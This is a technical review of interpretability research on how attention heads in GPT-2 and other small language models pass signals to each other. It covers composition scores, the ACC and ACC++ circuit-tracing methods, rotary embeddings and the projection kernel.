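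More recently, *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can use list positions by asking them for the item at a given place in a short list, counting from the start, from the end or from another item. This task is closer to the repair experiment in GPT-2, because the question supplies the position and the model only has to retrieve the item. It does not test order sensitivity, which would require reordering a prompt whose answer should stay the same.

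Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four 27% of the time. In lists of 20 letters, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 found the letter at a given position 83.9% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16.1% when it was counted from the end. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 22.9% and 5.8%. Scale therefore helped much more with positions counted from the start than with those counted from the end. The 9-billion-parameter version reported the length of such lists almost perfectly, so an inability to count does not explain the errors.

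Those models answered immediately. When they could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning first, the average accuracy of the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 63% to 94%, but the smallest models improved little. Written reasoning lets a model work around the limits of a single pass, an option GPT-2 did not have in the Laundry List task.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models number each item as they read it. A model could then look up a position from the start directly, but would have to subtract to find a position from the end. This is speculation, as they did not examine the models' internals. If they are right, the backward failures have a different cause from crowding, because the model would have to calculate which position to look for even if each item's position were clear.

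## From single channels to whole circuits

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task is a diagram of heads and arrows. An arrow from head 7.9 to head 9.9 means that changing the first affects the second, but it doesn't show what passes between them. *Talking Heads* uses components to identify this signal as a direction in the residual stream, which a researcher can edit without changing the rest of head 7.9.

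The direction also helps to find more connections between heads. Component 7.9.6 reads along one direction and writes along another, so an earlier head that writes along its read direction, or a later head that reads along its write direction, may belong to the same circuit. Searching for such heads requires only the weights, and Merullo and colleagues tried it twice.

### Searching the weights

Merullo and colleagues first scored 7.9.6 against the heads before and after it. Many members of the IOI circuit stood out from the other heads, as they had not in whole-head scores. The team judged this by eye and gave no count of hits and misses. They call the result almost the full circuit in the main text and a large chunk of it in the appendix.

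This was an easy test, because the researchers already knew that head 7.9 mattered and which other heads to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have to start from 9,216 components, 64 in each of 144 heads. They would also miss connections like the one from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, where no component stands out.

Their other trial was closer to a real search. They scored every component in layers 0 to 8 against the QK matrix of mover head 9.9 and kept the best one from each head. Components 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0 scored high, and earlier circuit studies had not linked their four heads to copying. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score of all.

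A score doesn't show what a head does, so "Talking Heads" also examines passages of web text in which each head put at least half its attention on one token. Head 6.2 spread its attention too widely to be studied this way. Heads 6.1 and 6.7 behaved somewhat like inhibition heads, but with less preference for items already named in a list. Head 8.3 often attended to a word that could plausibly come next.

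### What head 8.3 does

Merullo and colleagues first ruled out two familiar roles for head 8.3. If it were a mover head, its output, translated into vocabulary, should match the token it attends to. Head 9.9 passed this test every time, but head 8.3 never did. The steering and deletion experiments had also shown that 8.3 was not acting as an inhibition head on IOI sentences.

They then tested whether head 8.3 looks for words that fit the context. They built 84 pairs of short texts from nine verbs and their typical objects. If so, the head should attend to "pork" after "I see the pork. I am eating", but not after "I see the pork. I am drinking". Its attention to the noun averaged about 35% when the verb fitted and about 5% when it did not. The texts were simple and all of one type.

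The evidence that 8.3 passes this information to 9.9 is much weaker. The researchers took web passages that strongly activated 8.3 and added −1,000 times the output direction of 8.3.0 to the residual stream. Head 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had picked out rose from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied from passage to passage. For comparison, the settings in the list experiments stayed between −100 and 100.

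One explanation in "Talking Heads" is that the two heads may need to attend to different tokens. For the phrase "the corridor", 8.3 attends to "corridor", but a head copying the whole phrase should start with "the". There may also be a more basic limit, because a single component sends only one number, which cannot by itself identify one word among hundreds. It can only favour tokens whose keys respond to the component's direction, so something else would have to mark the relevant word first. Searching the weights did lead to a head with an interesting and previously unknown behaviour, but it remains unclear whether 8.3 and 9.9 form a working circuit.

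### Choosing components for each prompt

Franco and Crovella learned of *Talking Heads* only after finishing their own 2024 study. They objected that it used hand-picked components and relied on a score that ignores the prompt, because different components matter for different prompts.

Their alternative starts from the attention score. If the QK matrix of a head has components with strengths σ_k and directions u_k and v_k, the score that position i gives to position j is a sum of 64 numbers:

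s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j)

A term is large only if the vector at i has a large part along u_k and the vector at j has a large part along v_k. A head can therefore use different components on different prompts, even though its weights are fixed.

To separate signal from noise, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose the terms are 10, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, so they are discarded as noise, leaving the components behind 10 and 7. In GPT-2 small, this usually left 20 components or fewer, and often just two or three. The scores were similarly sparse on ordinary text unrelated to the name task.

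They then measured how much each earlier head had written along the remaining directions, kept the smallest group of heads that supplied 70% of the total, and repeated the procedure for those heads. They traced 256 IOI prompts this way, starting from the three mover heads. After they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the remaining heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and the remaining heads included 69% of the heads in that circuit.

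Some of the extra heads may be part of the circuit. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds into both 4.11 and 8.6. Removing the signal on a connection usually lowered the model's preference for the right name, and strengthening the signal raised it.

In general, the relevant components depend on the input, but this matters less within one task. On the IOI prompts, heads 8.6 and 9.9 each used a fairly consistent set of components, so a fixed choice like 8.6.2 can work there. Assuming that the same component carries the signal on unrelated text would be riskier.

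### From attention scores to attention weights

Softmax makes the attention a token receives depend on the scores of all the tokens, so a token with a high score can still get little attention if another scores higher. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore asked what causes a head to attend to one token instead of the others. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

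An attention weight can't be divided directly among the parts that contributed to it, because softmax is not a sum. As Franco and Crovella explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the poster for that paper, ACC replaces the weight with "relative attention", the token's score minus the average score of all other tokens. This is a sum, so one can divide it exactly, first among the components of the QK matrix and then among the earlier parts of the model.

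A drawback of the replacement is that ACC can give credit to parts of the model that only lower the score of a token that already gets almost no attention. For example, if three tokens have scores of 5, 4 and −10, softmax gives the first about 73% of the attention, the second 27% and the third almost none. Lowering the third score to −20 raises the first token's relative attention from 8 to 13 but hardly changes the attention weights.

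ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works with the attention weight itself. It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, one of which attends to the other.
2. Split the residual-stream vector at the attending token into the outputs of the embedding and of each earlier head and MLP.
3. Project each of these outputs onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of an earlier part and a direction is a candidate signal. For head 9.9, there are about 7,500.
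4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and remove them from the top down until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing the output of a non-linear function among its inputs. For a candidate c and an attended token j, the credit is

IG_c = ∫₀¹ p_j(t) (C_cj − Σ_k C_ck p_k(t)) dt

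Here C_ck is the amount the candidate adds to the score of token k, and p_k(t) is the attention token k would receive if all scores were multiplied by t. A candidate gets credit for raising token j's score by more than the attention-weighted average increase. Tokens that receive little attention have little weight in that average, which largely removes the problem with ACC.

ACC++ repeats the search for signals at the attended token, this time removing each candidate from all the competing tokens as well. To build a circuit, it starts with the parts of the model that directly affect the answer's score and works backwards through every head it finds. Unlike path patching, this needs only one run of the model per prompt and no comparison prompts.

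| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The table shows the average size of the graphs for the IOI task. A head can appear as several nodes, because each pair of tokens it connects counts separately. The graphs shrank most in Gemma-2 2B, from 688 nodes to 87, yet ACC++ matched previously published circuits about as well as ACC did. Removing the ACC++ signals changed the models' performance on the task much more than removing random signals did.

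Most of the signals used a single direction. This extends the main idea of *Talking Heads* to a larger model, Gemma-2 2B, and to two further tasks, but the method is biased towards finding few directions. It stops as soon as the attention weight drops below a threshold, about 17% for a 15-token IOI prompt, so it finds enough of the signal to break the connection, and other directions may carry the rest.

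The last column also needs care, because a signal can count as interpretable even if its description is vague. One language model generated a short description from 40 passages in which the signal was strong. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues called the signal interpretable if the description fitted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for the thousands of signals they tested. The median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2, 65% in Pythia and 60% in Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

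### One task, several circuits

Since ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a model always solves a task the same way. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts using 15 sentence templates and both orders of the names. They compared the resulting circuits by the share of connections and directions they had in common, then grouped similar ones.

GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups, according to which name came first. Pythia's circuits grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence. Gemma's separated somewhat by name order, but many groups mixed both orders and several wordings.

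In GPT-2, head 9.9 belongs to both groups of circuits but receives different signals in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, it cannot be the second item, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

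The signals that head 9.9 receives at the final word point in partly opposite directions in the two groups. The inhibition channel in *Talking Heads* would produce this pattern, because its sign depends on which position the model should avoid. But the two kinds of prompt must also use different directions, because the grouping ignored sign and counted only which directions a circuit used.

A diagram of whole heads would leave out much of this, along with some differences between languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task used mostly the same heads and MLPs, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

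One head can also carry out several independent computations on a single prompt, each along its own singular directions. This is the main result of *Beyond Components*, by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, which used an optimisation procedure to select the directions of a head that matter for a task. Head 9.9, for example, has three functions. "Mover head" describes what 9.9 does overall, and a circuit that treats it as one node merges these separate computations.

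### Rotary position embeddings

Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key composition scores for every model. GPT-2 tells its heads about word order by adding a position vector to each token at the start. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings instead. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, so the attention score becomes

(R_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K x_j

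where R_i is the rotation for position i. The rotation sits between W_Q and W_K and depends on the distance between the tokens. A head therefore has one QK matrix for tokens that are five apart and another for tokens that are six apart, and the composition score needs a single matrix. Merullo and colleagues blame non-linearities for the problem, but a rotation is linear. The obstacle is that it changes with distance.

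ACC had already dealt with this by using a separate matrix for each distance. ACC++ moves the rotation into the token vectors. It replaces x_i with M_i x_i, where

M_i = W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q

and W_Q⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_Q, a matrix for which W_Q W_Q⁺ is the identity. Applying W_Q to the new vector gives R_i W_Q x_i, exactly the rotated query. The same trick with W_K gives the rotated key. The score is then an ordinary product with the fixed matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, and one SVD per head is enough. This works if W_Q and W_K use all 64 of their dimensions without being close to losing one, which Franco and colleagues confirmed for the models they studied.

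Pythia-160m uses rotary embeddings, which could complicate the analysis in *Talking Heads*. The rotation does not affect the link from induction head 4.11 to component 6.6.2, because value composition involves only OV matrices. Path patching identified both heads in the link from 6.6 to mover head 9.5, but Merullo and colleagues do not explain how they singled out component 6.6.2. As in GPT-2, they may have deleted the components one at a time and measured the loss of inhibition, which would not require a composition score.

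ACC++ does not remove the limitation for a search that uses only the weights, because it needs a prompt in which each token has a position. Merullo and colleagues suggested, but did not try, a simpler solution, which was to compare the earlier head's output with the later head's query or key matrix alone. This works because the rotation happens inside the head's 64 dimensions, after W_Q has read from the residual stream, so it does not change which part of the stream the head reads.

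### A better score for whole heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this simpler score along with a new one, the projection kernel. Their starting point was the original composition score's bias towards a head's strongest directions. Suppose the earlier head writes along directions u_i with strengths s_i, and the later head reads along directions q_k with strengths t_k. The squared score is then

CS² = Σ_{i,k} t_k² s_i² (q_k · u_i)² / (Σ_k t_k² · Σ_i s_i²)

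The overlap between two directions counts in proportion to the squares of both strengths. The projection kernel drops the strengths:

PK = Σ_{i,k} (q_k · u_i)²

The overlap score ranges from 0, when the heads' subspaces are orthogonal, to 64, when they are the same. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. One exactly shared direction would add roughly 0.84, or almost eight standard deviations, so even a one-dimensional channel could in principle be visible without splitting the heads. But trained heads vary more than random subspaces do, and they may overlap for reasons unrelated to the channel of interest.

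To compare the scores, Yamagiwa and colleagues marked 36 of GPT-2's 144 heads as belonging to IOI-related classes. They ranked 9,504 pairs of heads by each score and checked how well the top pairs in each ranking picked out the marked heads. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads are marked.

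| Score | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score with separate matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |

The original composition score was barely better than chance on average, and slightly worse than chance for queries and values. Using separate matrices helped a little, and the projection kernel helped much more, except for values. The projection kernel also had the best average in BLOOM-560M and in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses rotary embeddings.

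A score does well in this comparison if it finds heads with a known role, whether or not the two heads in a pair communicate. Some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head, scored low on the projection kernel. The comparison also tests the projection kernel only against the undecomposed composition score, which *Talking Heads* had already found too noisy, so it does not show that the projection kernel would beat the component scores of Merullo and colleagues.

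Scoring one component at a time removes the strengths of the earlier head but keeps those of the later one. The projection kernel removes both but adds up the overlap across all 64 directions, so it does not identify which of them carries a signal. One could combine the two methods by measuring how much of a single component's output direction lies in the subspace that the later head reads.

Head 4.7 had no known role in the IOI circuit, but it had unusually high projection kernel scores with many earlier and later heads. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model, they found that 4.7 attends mostly from each token to itself. It may relay information from earlier heads to later ones, but the residual stream already carries that information forward, so they left open what the head contributes.
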